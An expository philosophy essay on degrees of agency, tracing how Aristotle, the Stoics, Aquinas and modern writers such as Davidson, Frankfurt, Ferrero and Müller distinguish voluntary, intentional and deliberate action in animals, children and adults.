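# Acting Without Deliberation: Degrees of Agency and What They Imply About Mind

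## Acting, acting voluntarily and acting after deliberation

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. The usual examples are people doing things on purpose and for reasons, like flipping a switch to light a room. Often these people have deliberated, meaning they have worked out what to do by comparing options, or the means to some end, before or while acting. But much of what looks like action involves no deliberation. Cats hunt, two-year-olds grab toys, commuters change gear while thinking about dinner, and some robots navigate unfamiliar rooms. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether animals and young children act at all and, if they do, what that shows about their minds. More recently, they have argued about the same questions for machines. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing closely related distinctions.

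### Five cases

A stone rolls down a hill. A doctor taps a patient below the kneecap and the leg kicks. A cat stalks a bird. A driver brakes from habit when the lights ahead turn red. A person weighs two job offers for a week and takes one.

The stone's rolling is something that happens to it, but in a broad sense of the word even a stone can act. Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, defines acting as causing a change, so a boulder that flattens a hut on its way down acts on the hut. He thinks this fits ordinary usage. "Build" means the same thing whether Paul builds a shed or wasps build a nest, and if we assume that Paul knew what he was doing, we do so because of what we know about people, not because of the verb. "Agent" and "patient" then name roles, so a boxer is the agent of the punch he lands and the patient of the one he takes. This usage is legitimate, but it puts the cat and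 the boulder in one class, and the argument about undeliberated action is largely about what separates them. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), draws a narrower line, between things that merely happen and doings, which have some point and belong to somebody, or at least to something.

The kick of the leg starts inside the patient's body, but the patient doesn't do it. Ferrero (2008) points out in *Action* that a spasm can send an arm up in just the way its owner might have raised it, so whether a movement is the person's own doing depends on what controls it, not on how it looks. A mechanism in the eye widens the pupil in dim light, whereas a person who reaches for a cup controls the movement themselves. Ferrero takes this contrast from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word "guidance" for ongoing control that would correct a movement if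 it went off course, and distinguished guidance by a part of the body from guidance by the whole agent.

The cat as a whole guides its behaviour, and that behaviour also has a goal. The cat flattens itself, changes its route when the bird hops, and stops stalking once it has the bird. Ferrero's marks of goal-directedness are roughly that the behaviour tends to bring the goal nearer, compensates for obstacles, persists for a while despite them, and ends when the goal is reached. He sees a difficulty in that a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl also "persists" after a nudge, and nobody wants to say that the marble has a goal. It is still an open question whether a finer description of outward behaviour can exclude the marble, or whether one has to suppose an inner representation of the goal.

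Is the cat's stalking voluntary? It is in the sense that Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, gave the word, where an act is voluntary if its source is in the agent and the agent is aware of the particular circumstances. That is a different property from being active. Hyman's examples pull the two apart in both directions. A sleeper who drags the blanket over himself acts, but not voluntarily, and a walker who treads on an ant takes the step voluntarily and kills the ant without knowing it. A child who likes being carried, on the other hand, is carried voluntarily and does nothing. (Hyman's own notion of the voluntary is stricter than Aristotle's, because it turns on the absence of compulsion. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint does so intentionally and perhaps not voluntarily, which fits the report in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Action, Knowledge, and Will* that being intentional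 does not, for Hyman, make an action voluntary.)

Ferrero distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of "intentional". On the weak reading, it means little more than purposive, perhaps with a mental representation of the purpose. The strong reading requires an understanding of goals as goals, a special knowledge of what one is doing and why, the ability to plan, and a willingness to give and ask for reasons. The cat's stalking is intentional on the weak reading. The driver's braking is plausibly intentional on both, since if a passenger asks why he braked, he can say that the lights changed. He didn't need to deliberate, because on Ferrero's account an intentional action is the sort of thing people standardly deliberate about, whether or not anyone did so this time. It can also be carried out automatically while attention is elsewhere. But Ferrero adds that past some point, which he doesn't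 specify, automatic execution and lack of awareness make human conduct more like what animals do than like fully intentional action.

Only the person with the job offers acts after deliberating. Aristotle calls the desire that results from deliberation *prohairesis*, usually translated as "choice".

| Case | Own doing, directed at an end | Voluntary (Aristotle's sense) | Intentional | Comes from deliberation | Capacity to deliberate |
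|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone rolls | No | No | No | No | No |
| Knee jerks | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cat stalks a bird | Yes | Yes | On the weak reading | No | Traditionally, no |
| Driver brakes from habit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person chooses a job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### An intermediate and a full sense of acting

The cat's behaviour falls between the boulder's and the job-seeker's. A system acts in the intermediate sense when its behaviour is its own doing and is directed at an end, but does not come from deliberation or choice. It acts in the full sense when its behaviour comes from deliberation, choice, or reflective endorsement of a reason.

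These labels are used here for convenience, and several traditions describe the same positions in their own terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Aristotle held that animals can move voluntarily but that only mature humans are capable of *praxis*, or action proper. Ferrero distinguishes "full-blooded" agency from lesser kinds. Frankfurt distinguished merely guiding one's behaviour from also identifying with the motive behind it, and thought that guidance was all one could require of animals and children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* puts intentional agency in the middle, with more basic kinds below it and more refined kinds, such as autonomous agency, above.

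The positions partly overlap, and the driver's case shows where they differ. If acting in the full sense requires actual deliberation, he acts only in the intermediate sense when he brakes. If it requires a reason that he would stand by on reflection, he acts in the full sense. Many disputes about habit are disagreements about which of these the full sense requires.

"Full" also does not mean "best". The encyclopedia's entry on action mentions the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, in which Butcher Ding stops thinking about his cutting and reaches such harmony with it that he no longer needs effort. On one reading, this is the highest form of skill, partly because he does not deliberate.

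### Two ways of not deliberating

The driver and the cat both act without deliberating, but the driver is able to deliberate and the cat, on the traditional view, is not. Aristotle mentions both cases in one sentence, saying that children and animals share in the voluntary but not in choice, and that people's spur-of-the-moment acts are voluntary but not chosen.

The driver's braking is an action even though he didn't deliberate first, so an action need not follow deliberation. Extending this argument to the cat requires a further premise, that the driver's unused capacity to deliberate contributes nothing to making his braking an action. A sceptic about animals can deny that premise. The driver can say why he braked. He is on his way to work, and he once thought about how to get there and decided to drive. Defenders of mental explanations make a similar point about skilled performance. According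 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency, they argue that driving and jazz improvisation may involve no conscious planning but are usually guided by the agent's longer-term goals and intentions. A dog chasing a ball has no such background if it can't deliberate or plan. Ferrero allows that a dog might have reasons for a chase, but denies that it could recognise them as reasons, so asking it for a justification makes no sense.

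The inference fails in the other direction too. If the cat acts with no capacity to deliberate, it doesn't follow that the driver acts in the same way when he brakes. He might, since Ferrero's remark about very automatic conduct suggests that some human behaviour is like the cat's. But a writer who thinks that reason changes everything a person does will say that the braking is a rational being's act even when no reasoning occurs. Showing that cats act without the capacity to deliberate gives that writer no reason to change their view.

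The argument from habit does at least show that if failing to deliberate before pouncing means that the cat isn't acting, then the driver isn't acting either, and very few people are prepared to say that. The sceptic then has to require the capacity to deliberate instead, which is harder to investigate. We know that the driver has this capacity because he deliberates on other days. We infer that an animal lacks it because it has never deliberated in any test we devised, but the tests may have been at fault. Small children are a still more awkward case, since they lack the capacity but are in the middle of acquiring it.

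### The causal theory of action

Most recent discussion starts from a theory that the American philosopher Donald Davidson set out in 1963. On this theory, a bodily movement is an intentional action when the agent has a desire and a belief that both make sense of the movement and cause it. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He might also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, which would make just as much sense of his going. Davidson argued that if Larry went for the haircut and not for the soda, the difference can only be that the first desire and belief caused the trip. They must also cause it in the right way. Davidson illustrated this with a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it, and this thought unnerves him so much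 that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers have made many proposals about what "the right way" is, but have not agreed on one. One prominent proposal is that the desire must keep guiding the movement, not just start it. In many later versions of the theory, the desire and belief also lead to an intention, which then causes the movement.

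The theory does not require deliberation. A belief and a desire can cause a movement without the agent's rehearsing them, so the theory can explain the driver with little difficulty. The cat is a harder case, because the theory makes intentional action depend on beliefs and desires, and Davidson denied that animals have beliefs. He also held that every action is intentional under some description. Together, these claims imply that animals do not act at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action, Davidson seems to have been committed to this conclusion, though he never stated it. One can keep the theory and avoid the conclusion by treating the theory as an account of one central kind of agency, which leaves room for simpler kinds.

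### Three questions, and what could answer them

Doubts about whether animals act usually rest on two premises, that acting requires certain features and that animals lack them. One can reply that acting requires less or that animals do have these features. The encyclopedia now calls scepticism about animal agency "a moribund view", which seems fair for cats and chimpanzees. But this is little guide to bacteria or robots, since the same kind of argument can be made about them using other features.

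Acting in the full sense may be a higher degree of what the cat does, or it may be a different kind of thing. Ferrero calls these the additive and transformative pictures. On the additive picture, humans keep the animal's powers and have planning and reflection on top of them. On the transformative picture, the new capacities alter the old ones, so human desire isn't animal desire with something added. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that if we take human intentional action as the model, it is hard to give a positive account of more elementary forms. We end up listing only the capacities the cat lacks.

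Which mental states we can infer from action depends on how we define action. If the causal theory accounts for all action, anything that acts has beliefs and desires. Defining action by guidance and goals leaves open which mental states an acting creature has. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that we can sometimes replace explanations that cite a desire with equally good ones that cite a drive. A desire is normally understood as a representational state, an inner state that stands for something, in this case whatever the creature wants. A drive need not be representational. So two people may agree that a creature acts but disagree about whether it has a mind that represents anything.

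Different kinds of evidence bear on different questions about acting. Ancient and medieval texts can establish who drew which distinction and how they used it, but they are not evidence about what animals can do. Arguments from cases, like those of the driver and the climber, can show that a definition of acting includes something its author would reject or excludes something its author would accept. These arguments are weaker where judgements waver, as they do over a sneeze. Experiments can help establish whether a given animal has the feature a definition requires. For instance, psychologists can find out whether a rat's behaviour changes when the outcome of that behaviour loses its value, but not whether such sensitivity is enough for acting. Observation of single cells shows how much an organism can adjust to circumstances without a nervous system, and anyone who proposes such adjustment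 as the mark of agency then has to decide whether a single cell is an agent.

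## Aristotle on animals and children who act without choosing

Aristotle brought animals and children into the *Nicomachean Ethics* to settle a point about excuses. Book III begins with the observation that people praise and blame what is voluntary but pardon, and sometimes pity, what is involuntary. Anyone who studies virtue or makes laws therefore needs to tell the two apart.

Aristotle accepts two excuses, force and ignorance. Force is an excuse when the movement starts from outside and the person contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm can't plead force. He wouldn't do it for its own sake, but he moves his own limbs and could have kept them still. Ignorance is an excuse only when it concerns the particulars, such as who somebody is or what a tool will do. Aristotle's examples include a mother who mistakes her son for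 an enemy and someone who thinks a spear has a guard on its point. Ignorance of how one ought to behave is no excuse. All other acts are voluntary, which is why Aristotle's definition mentions both the source of the act and the agent's awareness.

Some people offer a third excuse, that anger or appetite made them do it. Aristotle first replies that other animals and children would then never act voluntarily. He doesn't argue further, evidently because he expects his readers to find this absurd, so he is assuming that animals and children act voluntarily rather than trying to prove it. His other replies concern human conduct in general. He thinks it ridiculous to take credit for the fine things one does out of desire while disowning the shameful ones. He also thinks it would be odd to call it involuntary to want things one ought to want, such as health and learning.

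### What choice adds

In the next chapter, having denied choice to children and other animals, Aristotle asks what choice is and suggests that it is what somebody arrives at by deliberating beforehand. He first rules out appetite and anger, since animals have both. A person who lacks self-control also acts from appetite against his own choice, so appetite and choice can conflict. Choice isn't wish, because people can wish to be immortal, or wish that a favourite actor would win a competition, but nobody chooses what they can't bring about. Nor is it opinion, because opinions are true or false, whereas choices are good or bad.

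The next chapter is about deliberation. According to Price (2016), in *Choice and Action in Aristotle*, deliberation starts with a wish for a goal that a person thinks is good and believes they can achieve. The person looks for ways of reaching it, may pick the easiest or the finest, and gives up if they meet an impossibility. They are undecided between actions until they choose, and then they have what Aristotle calls a deliberate desire for something in their own power. On this account, people choose to go for a walk in order to be healthy, but they don't choose to be healthy.

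Scholars disagree about whether choosing means selecting from options. Price thinks it does, because Aristotle explains the Greek word for choice in the *Eudemian Ethics*, his other major ethical work, as taking one thing before another. Bobzien (2014), in *Choice and Moral Responsibility*, thinks choice is a desire rather than an act of selecting, and that it normally lasts from the moment of judgement until the action is complete. On both readings, choice comes from reasoning, and Aristotle denies that animals can reason.

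Price adds that people deliberate intentionally, but they don't first deliberate about how to deliberate. If they had to, they would face a regress. So even a carefully chosen human act depends on thinking that the agent started without deliberating about it.

### Do animals act at all?

Elsewhere Aristotle denies that animals are capable of *praxis*, or action proper. In the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that beasts have perception but no share in *praxis*. In the second book of the *Eudemian Ethics*, he says that humans are the only animals that are sources of action. Two chapters later, he adds that people don't describe children or animals as acting, only those who are already able to act on reasoning.

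Elsewhere, Aristotle does say that animals act. He argues that anger is no excuse because, if it were, animals would never act voluntarily, and his verb there is *prattein*, to act, from which the noun *praxis* comes. He also describes animals as acting in his biological works. Müller (2015), in *Aristotle on Agency and Responsibility in the Eudemian Ethics*, cites a chapter of *Parts of Animals* for this use of *praxis*. The sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* also belongs to the *Eudemian Ethics*, so the *Nicomachean Ethics* as it has come down to us contains both the claim that animals act voluntarily and the denial that beasts act. This makes it hard to explain the conflict by supposing that Aristotle changed his mind between the two works.

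Müller argues that Aristotle uses "act" in two senses. In the strict sense, only a being that acts through reasoning acts. In the broad sense, animals and children act too, and what is voluntary counts as action in this broad sense. Müller's main evidence is the *Eudemian Ethics*, where Aristotle says that compulsion in animals is of the same kind as in a stone thrown upwards, because an animal lives by desire alone and has no faculty of reason to oppose it. Müller takes this comparison to mean only that an animal, like the stone, can be compelled only by something outside it. On this reading, the passage leaves open whether an animal moves voluntarily when nothing outside interferes, and does not imply that it then moves as involuntarily as a falling stone.

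Müller supports his reading with the case of a man called Balder, whom a slow crowd pushes down a street he doesn't want to walk down. Balder is doing something, because he is walking, but he does it involuntarily, because none of his desires explains it. If the crowd goes away and Balder walks down the street because he feels like it, he walks voluntarily, even though he hasn't reasoned about it. A child or an animal could feel like walking down the street too. Because Müller invented the case, it can't show that Aristotle drew this conclusion, but it does show that Aristotle's conditions for compulsion don't include reasoning and that removing the compulsion doesn't add any.

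David Charles reads the *Eudemian Ethics* differently. In a passage that Müller quotes, he says that voluntary agents need a kind of thought with which to ask "shall I do this or that?" and to search for what is best. On his reading, animals and children lack it and so don't act voluntarily. Müller replies first that if voluntary action required deliberation, every voluntary act would be chosen, which Aristotle repeatedly denies. Charles could answer that the agent needs only the capacity to deliberate, which an adult who acts suddenly still has. Müller's second reply is more damaging. He argues that the agent has to know only whom the act affects, what it is done with and what it is for, and that perception and memory can supply all of this. A cat stalking a mouse knows that she is about to catch a meal, and a child knows that she is drawing Cinderella to show her parents. Still, Müller's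 case is indirect, because he shows that nothing in the *Eudemian Ethics* excludes animals from the voluntary but not that Aristotle includes them.

Bobzien holds that *praxis* is specifically human and requires a capacity to reason, which is why people don't say that toddlers perform actions. Müller can accept this as an account of the strict sense. There is sharper disagreement about the remark that animals act voluntarily. Carron (2019), in *Aristotle on Blaming Animals*, quotes Bobzien's view that Aristotle begins from common opinion about the voluntary and only later explains the psychology behind it. The remark about animals might then be a common opinion that Aristotle doesn't endorse. This reading is possible for the argument about anger, but harder to believe of the next chapter, where Aristotle states in his own voice that animals share in the voluntary and uses this to show that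 choice is narrower.

### A thirsty animal

Aristotle's fullest account of what happens when an animal acts without deliberating is in his short treatise *On the Motion of Animals* (*De Motu Animalium*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025), the treatise addresses how the soul moves the body.

In the sixth chapter, Aristotle lists intellect, imagination, purpose, wish and appetite as the things that move a living creature, then reduces them to mind and desire. He groups perception and imagination with mind because they too are ways of judging what is there. Appetite and wish are forms of desire. He can therefore explain movement in humans and other animals the same way: a creature becomes aware of an object through some kind of cognition and pursues it because of some kind of desire.

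In the seventh chapter, Aristotle compares acting to drawing a conclusion. The two kinds of premise concern what is good and what is possible, and the conclusion is the action itself. People often skip an obvious premise. Someone who thinks that walking is good for a man doesn't stop to consider that he is a man. Aristotle's next example involves no reflection at all: "I want to drink, says appetite; this is drink, says sense", and the creature drinks at once.

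Suppose a thirsty dog sees water in a pond. Its appetite serves as the premise about what is good, and its perception of the water serves as the premise about what is possible. These are enough for the dog to drink without deciding to or asking whether it would be a good idea. Aristotle says that desire is here "a substitute for inquiry or reflection". He doesn't limit this to animals, so the same description fits a person who reaches for a glass in the middle of a conversation.

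A dog that is thirsty at home and sets off for the pond can't be responding to the sight of water. Aristotle explains such cases by *phantasia*, usually translated as "imagination", through which things can appear to an animal that isn't perceiving them. In the third book of *On the Soul*, he says that in other animals imagination takes the place of thinking. He distinguishes perceptual imagination, which other animals have, from deliberative imagination, which only beings that can calculate have. Calculation is needed because deciding whether to do this or that means measuring the options by a single standard, which requires making one appearance out of several.

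Suppose there are two ponds, one near and muddy, the other clear but far away. If the dog can't compare them, it presumably goes wherever its desire is stronger. Müller similarly says that an animal's desires compete only in intensity. But he also says that an animal could be extremely clever at finding out which desire to act on, though it can't ask whether a desire is worth having. Aristotle therefore draws the line between animals and humans at comparing options, while Müller draws it at evaluating one's own desires. A dog that finds out which pond is worth the walk would be on the human side of Aristotle's line but not of Müller's.

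Aristotle also compares the movements of animals to those of automatic puppets, in which a tiny movement releases the levers. His point seems to be that a small change inside an animal can produce a large movement of its limbs. In an animal, these changes are perceiving, imagining and desiring, so the comparison need not mean that the dog is a device that doesn't act at all.

### Instinct and learning

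By the definition in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the dog drinks voluntarily. The source is its own appetite, and it is aware that this is water. Müller's account makes the case less clear, because he adds a condition. A stone falls because it is a stone, and any other stone of the same size and shape would fall in the same way, so the fall isn't due to this stone in particular. Müller thinks that the same holds for impulses that every member of a species has, such as a baby's suckling or a cat's rubbing against things to mark its territory. He calls such behaviour instinctual and says that it is neither compelled nor voluntary. An animal acts voluntarily only on impulses that it has acquired in its own life. A kitten has an instinct to chase, but it learns from its mother what to chase and how. Grubs acquire no impulses at all, so on this view they do nothing voluntarily. (Müller presents this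 as a correction of the contemporary philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who treats everything that animals do as instinctive.)

Every dog gets thirsty, so on Müller's condition a puppy's first drink isn't voluntary, though an older dog's trip to a pond it has learned to find might be. The condition has some basis in the text, since Aristotle says in the *Eudemian Ethics* that nobody earns praise or blame for what comes about by necessity, luck or nature. Müller's example of something we do only by nature is digesting an apple. But when Aristotle discusses compulsion, he contrasts outside forces with the impulse inside the animal, and in the lines Müller translates he doesn't mention how the animal came by that impulse. When he argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that acts done from appetite are voluntary, he doesn't exclude appetites that the whole species shares.

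Müller's interpretation also faces a difficulty about people, which Schauber (2003) raises against another interpreter, Jean Roberts, in *Aristotle on Animals, Agency, and Voluntariness*. Roberts connects the voluntary with desires that could have been different. Hunger isn't such a desire, so a man who steals food because he is hungry would seem not to act voluntarily, which is implausible. Müller might reply that the man has learned to get food by stealing, and that this part of his motivation is his own, but that reply wouldn't explain the case of the puppy. Müller's distinction between a broad and a strict sense of acting has much better support than his claim that instinctive behaviour is never voluntary, and one can accept the distinction without the claim.

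### Praise and blame

If people praise and blame what is voluntary, and a dog can bite voluntarily, then the dog might be to blame for biting. Carron sorts interpretations of Aristotle on this question into three groups. The first denies that Aristotle means to hold animals responsible. Terence Irwin, for instance, argues that responsibility requires the capacity for choice. Martha Nussbaum takes a middle position, that it is right to praise and blame young children, but not animals, because doing so helps form the children's capacities. Carron objects that Aristotle never separates children from animals in this way. The third group, which includes Richard Sorabji, Müller and Carron himself, accepts that animals can be responsible for what they do.

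Carron thinks responsibility has two levels. A dog, a child or an adult can have synchronic responsibility, which is responsibility for a particular voluntary act at the time of acting. Only adults who can choose also have diachronic responsibility, which extends over time. A man who has drunk heavily for years may no longer be able to stop himself, but he is responsible for what he does now because his earlier voluntary acts made him this kind of person. Animals never have diachronic responsibility because they can't form a character without choice.

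Carron cites the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* to show that an act can deserve blame without choice. Aristotle says there that someone who harms another person knowingly but without deliberating, for example in anger, commits an injustice, although this doesn't make him an unjust person. This is good evidence about human beings who could have deliberated but didn't, but it doesn't show that a being without the capacity for choice can commit an injustice. Carron extends the argument to animals through children, who also lack choice and whom we blame. But as he says himself, what children do normally contributes to their adult character, so there is a reason for blaming them that doesn't apply to dogs.

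Schauber denies that Aristotle is presenting a theory of moral responsibility in these chapters. She thinks his subject is when to express praise and blame, and that we can praise someone without holding them responsible. She gives three examples. Barbara says "Good Alice!" and gives her puppy a treat when it sits. Susie's parents smile at her when she shares her toys. George gives up an evening at the cinema to drive a child to her school play, and his friends call him a nice man. George's friends praise him because he deserves it, while Barbara and the parents want to influence future behaviour. They could only hope to do that if the behaviour is voluntary, since, as Aristotle says, nobody tries to persuade us not to feel hot or hungry.

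Schauber adds that voluntariness is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. She brushes her teeth voluntarily every day, but nobody praises or blames her for it. Aristotle also approves of punishing people for harm they did in ignorance of the particulars, if the ignorance was their own fault. She argues that people deserve praise or blame because they can judge an action to be good or bad. A trained dog can resist an urge, but not because it thinks that giving in would be wrong.

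Carron and Schauber disagree less than they seem to. Carron avoids the word "moral" too, and both agree that people praise animals and that an animal can't be answerable for its character. They differ over whether a dog can deserve to be blamed. Aristotle doesn't say that it can, and in the two chapters where he says that animals act voluntarily, he never mentions anyone praising or blaming one. His opening remark may mean only that whatever people praise and blame is voluntary, which doesn't imply that everything voluntary is open to praise and blame. This favours Schauber, but her account of why animals don't deserve blame is largely her own. She allows that they can work out means to their ends and even weigh reasons, which is considerably more than Aristotle allows.

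On Müller's reading, an adult who gives in to appetite against his better judgement is to blame for more than the act, because he is also responsible for having become a person who acts like that. If a man speaks sharply to a waiter without thinking, we can criticise both what he did and his character, whereas if a dog snaps at the waiter, we can criticise at most what it did.

### Is the broad sense only a manner of speaking?

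Aristotle's conditions for voluntary action give one reason to think that "the dog drinks voluntarily" is meant literally, unlike "the sea is angry". The conditions sort the things that happen with a dog into different classes. If its owner carries it away from the pond, the movement is forced. If it laps up poison that looks like water, it acts in ignorance. If it drinks at the pond, it acts voluntarily. Telling these cases apart requires asking where the movement started and what the dog was aware of, and the second question can't be asked about a stone. Aristotle calls an act done in ignorance involuntary only if the agent is pained by it and regrets it, and otherwise "not voluntary". He doesn't say whether a dog can regret anything, so it is uncertain which term applies to the dog that drinks poison.

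Aristotle also explains the dog's drinking and a thirsty man's in the same way, by a desire and a perception. If the explanation is literally true of the man, we need a further argument to show that it is only a figure of speech when applied to the dog. When Aristotle denies that children and animals act, he writes that we do not *say* that a child acts. This is a claim about usage, so this passage at least is a weak basis for treating the denial as the literal truth and the rest as loose talk.

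Another of Müller's arguments is less convincing. He points out that one leopard can stalk better than another, so what a leopard does can be judged a success or a failure. That is true, but one heart can also pump better than another, and hearts don't act. Standards of success may come with acting, but they aren't enough to make something an action. Müller's argument also needs the claim that the leopard itself, through its own desires and what it has learned, is the cause of how it stalks.

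The broad sense is still too broad to match the intermediate sense of acting, which requires an end. It includes Balder's walk in the crowd, which serves none of his ends. The closest match in Aristotle to the intermediate sense is what is voluntary but not chosen.

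## The Stoics and Aquinas on what animals lack

Aristotle held that adults differ from animals and children in making choices, which come from deliberation. The Stoics, a school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BCE, thought that adults accept or reject the way things appear to them before acting, while animals simply respond. Adults do this even when they don't compare options, so it happens far more often than deliberation. More than fifteen centuries later, Thomas Aquinas returned to Aristotle's view that animals share in voluntary action and tried to say to what extent.

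### The scale of self-motion

Most early Stoic writing is lost, and one of the clearest versions of the scheme comes from Origen, a Christian theologian. In *On the Principles*, he sorts everything that moves by the source of its motion. Stones and logs move only when something outside moves them. Plants and animals have a cause of motion in themselves. Plants, which have no soul on this scheme, move "out of themselves", whereas animals move "from themselves", because an impression arises in them and prompts an impulse. An impression (*phantasia*, Aristotle's word for imagination) is the way something appears to the animal, and an impulse is what gets it moving. A spider, for example, has an impression of weaving and sets about weaving. Origen thinks that the spider has nothing beyond this capacity for impressions, whereas human beings also have reason, which judges impressions, accepting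 some and rejecting others.

Origen doesn't name the Stoics here. Hahm, in *A Neglected Stoic Argument for Human Responsibility*, points out that the ancient commentator Simplicius credits them with the same labels for kinds of motion, though he explains the labels differently. Hahm also shows that each class in Origen's scheme keeps the motions of the classes below it. Someone can carry a dog like a stone, and the dog grows like a plant, but only moving by impulse makes it an animal. In *On Prayer*, written about ten years later, Origen uses this scheme against people who hold that external causes produce everything we do. He argues that if they were right, we wouldn't be animals, let alone rational ones.

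Animals on this scale have minds as well as a motion of their own. According to *The Stoics on Mental Representation* (Caston, 2018), the Stoics treated representation as the mark of the mental and held that it distinguishes animals from plants. A Stoic couldn't accept Sterelny's suggestion that a drive might explain what an animal does without representing anything.

### Assent

Assent is the mind's acceptance of an impression as true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Philosophy of Mind* explains that human impressions are thoughts whose content can be put into words, and that a person assents to this content. Suppose a thirsty walker and her thirsty dog come to a pond. The dog sees the water and drinks. The walker has the thought that drinking would be good, and if she accepts it, an impulse follows and she drinks. If she remembers that a farm upstream drains into the pond,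 she can reject the thought and not drink.

A person can assent without deliberating. The walker may accept the thought at once, without considering anything else, and some Stoics held that a clear enough perception compels assent. The driver who brakes from habit has presumably assented to the thought that he should stop, so a Stoic could treat his braking as the act of a rational being even though he never deliberated. The Stoic requirement for acting in the full sense is therefore easier to meet than a requirement of deliberation.

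Origen illustrates what assent adds with the example of a man who has resolved to be chaste and meets a woman who tries to seduce him. If he gives in, he can't claim that she was the complete cause, because a man with better training would have resisted in the same situation. Origen says that although we don't control what appears to us, what we make of it is up to our reason. The spider's weaving comes only from an impression and the spider's nature. Because the spider hasn't evaluated either, it can't be answerable for its weaving, even though it is the source of it.

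According to Vogt in *The Agency of the World*, the early Stoics thought that assent reflects a person's state of mind. Given who she is, she will act in a certain way, and we praise her for being someone who would do a good thing. Vogt warns against reading them as saying that people, unlike spiders, could have done otherwise. The paper *Rational assent and self-reversion* likewise explains accountability in Stoicism by the way assent responds to reasons. If a farmer tells the walker about the drains, she may decide not to drink, but telling the dog won't change what it does.

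Small children are in the same position as the dog until they develop reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that nature gives animals and children a first impulse towards self-preservation, which adults scrutinize using reason.

The Stoics may not have denied animals assent altogether, despite what the standard accounts suggest. Goulet-Cazé (2011), in *A propos de l'assentiment stoïcien*, cites several ancient texts in favour of animal assent and treats one by the Stoic Hierocles as decisive. On her reading, assent and a second Stoic term, *eixis*, or yielding, refer to a single act, which is a yielding insofar as an impression carries the mind along and an assent insofar as reason controls it. An animal might then yield to impressions without being able to control what it yields to. She suspects that later Stoics dropped the word *eixis* because it made people look too much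 like animals. Stevens (1996), in *Impulse and Animal Action in Stoic Psychology*, questions the related assumption that impulse requires assent. Even if both are right, animals still lack the rational judgement of impressions on which Origen bases responsibility.

### Perfect and imperfect knowledge of an end

Aquinas asked around 1270, in his *Summa Theologiae*, whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals. His discussion, translated on New Advent as *The voluntary and the involuntary*, begins with three objections. The first is that "voluntary" comes from *voluntas*, meaning will, and will belongs to reason, which animals lack. The second is that voluntary acts lead to praise and blame, and animals deserve neither. The third is that people are masters of their actions, but animals, in a phrase from the eighth-century theologian John of Damascus, "act not; rather are they acted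 upon". Aquinas counters with Aristotle's statement that animals and children share in the voluntary. He adds that John says the same, so he needs an account that allows both of John's statements to be true.

Aquinas had prepared for this in the previous article. A stone thrown upwards moves because of something outside it, while a falling stone moves because of something within it. But the falling stone does not know where it is going, so something else must have given it its tendency towards that end. Aquinas keeps Aristotle's requirement that a voluntary act have its source in the agent, but he requires some knowledge of the end, where Aristotle required awareness of the circumstances.

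Aquinas argues that a voluntary act needs an inner source, but that this source needn't be the first cause. One of his examples is a lion that sees a stag coming and starts to move towards it. The stag sets off the movement from outside, but the movement can still have its source in the lion.

He then divides knowledge of an end into two kinds. Perfect knowledge means grasping the thing that is the end, knowing it as an end, and knowing how the means relate to it. Imperfect knowledge means only grasping the thing. A hunter after the same stag knows that the stag is his goal and that circling downwind is a way of getting it, so he can deliberate and then pursue it or not. The lion has only its senses and what Aquinas calls the estimative power. *Approaching Other Animals with Caution* (De Haan, 2019) explains this power as the ability to perceive what things offer an animal, good or bad, so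 that a sheep perceives a wolf as a predator and flees. The lion perceives the stag as something to chase and moves at once, without thinking of the stag as a goal or of running as a means.

For Aquinas, perfect knowledge leads to the perfect voluntary, which only rational beings have, and imperfect knowledge leads to the imperfect voluntary, which animals can have too. This distinction lets him accept much of the objections. He agrees with Damascene that animals aren't masters of their actions, because mastery depends on being able to deliberate, and deliberating reason is open to opposite courses. Carron's dog would not be to blame for biting, because praise and blame belong only to what is perfectly voluntary. Animals also have no will, since will is rational appetite, but the word "voluntary" can extend to them because they participate in will through a likeness to it, in that some kind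 of knowledge moves them to an end.

### Intention, choice and command

Later in the same part of the *Summa*, Aquinas goes through the components of human action and asks whether animals have them. He says they have intention only in a loose sense. An arrow "intends" the target in that it is heading there, and animals intend their ends in this way because natural instinct moves them. In the strict sense, to intend something is to direct a movement towards it, which only reason can do. Aquinas says that animals don't move in the belief that moving will get them what they want.

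Aquinas denies animals choice on different grounds. Choosing means taking one thing in preference to another, so a being whose nature fixes it on one thing has nothing to choose. Nature directs the human will only towards the good in general and leaves open which particular goods to pursue, but it fixes an animal's appetite on particular things. When a sheep eats one kind of grass and refuses another, Aquinas says, it no more chooses than fire does when it goes up rather than down.

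Aquinas also considers an objection to his claim that animals can't choose. A hound tracking a stag comes to a place where the road divides into three. It sniffs at two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. The hound seems to have reasoned that the stag took one of the three roads, and that since it didn't take the first or the second, it must have taken the third. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus attributes an earlier version of the story to Chrysippus, the third head of the Stoic school, though Aquinas doesn't mention him.

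Aquinas answers that orderly movement can come from the reason of whoever set a thing in motion. An arrow flies straight at the target as though it could steer, and clocks and other machines move in an orderly way though they can't reason. He holds that natural things are related to God's art as clocks are to human art, so the order in the hound's behaviour comes from God's reason. His evidence that the hound itself doesn't reason is that all animals with the same nature act in the same way.

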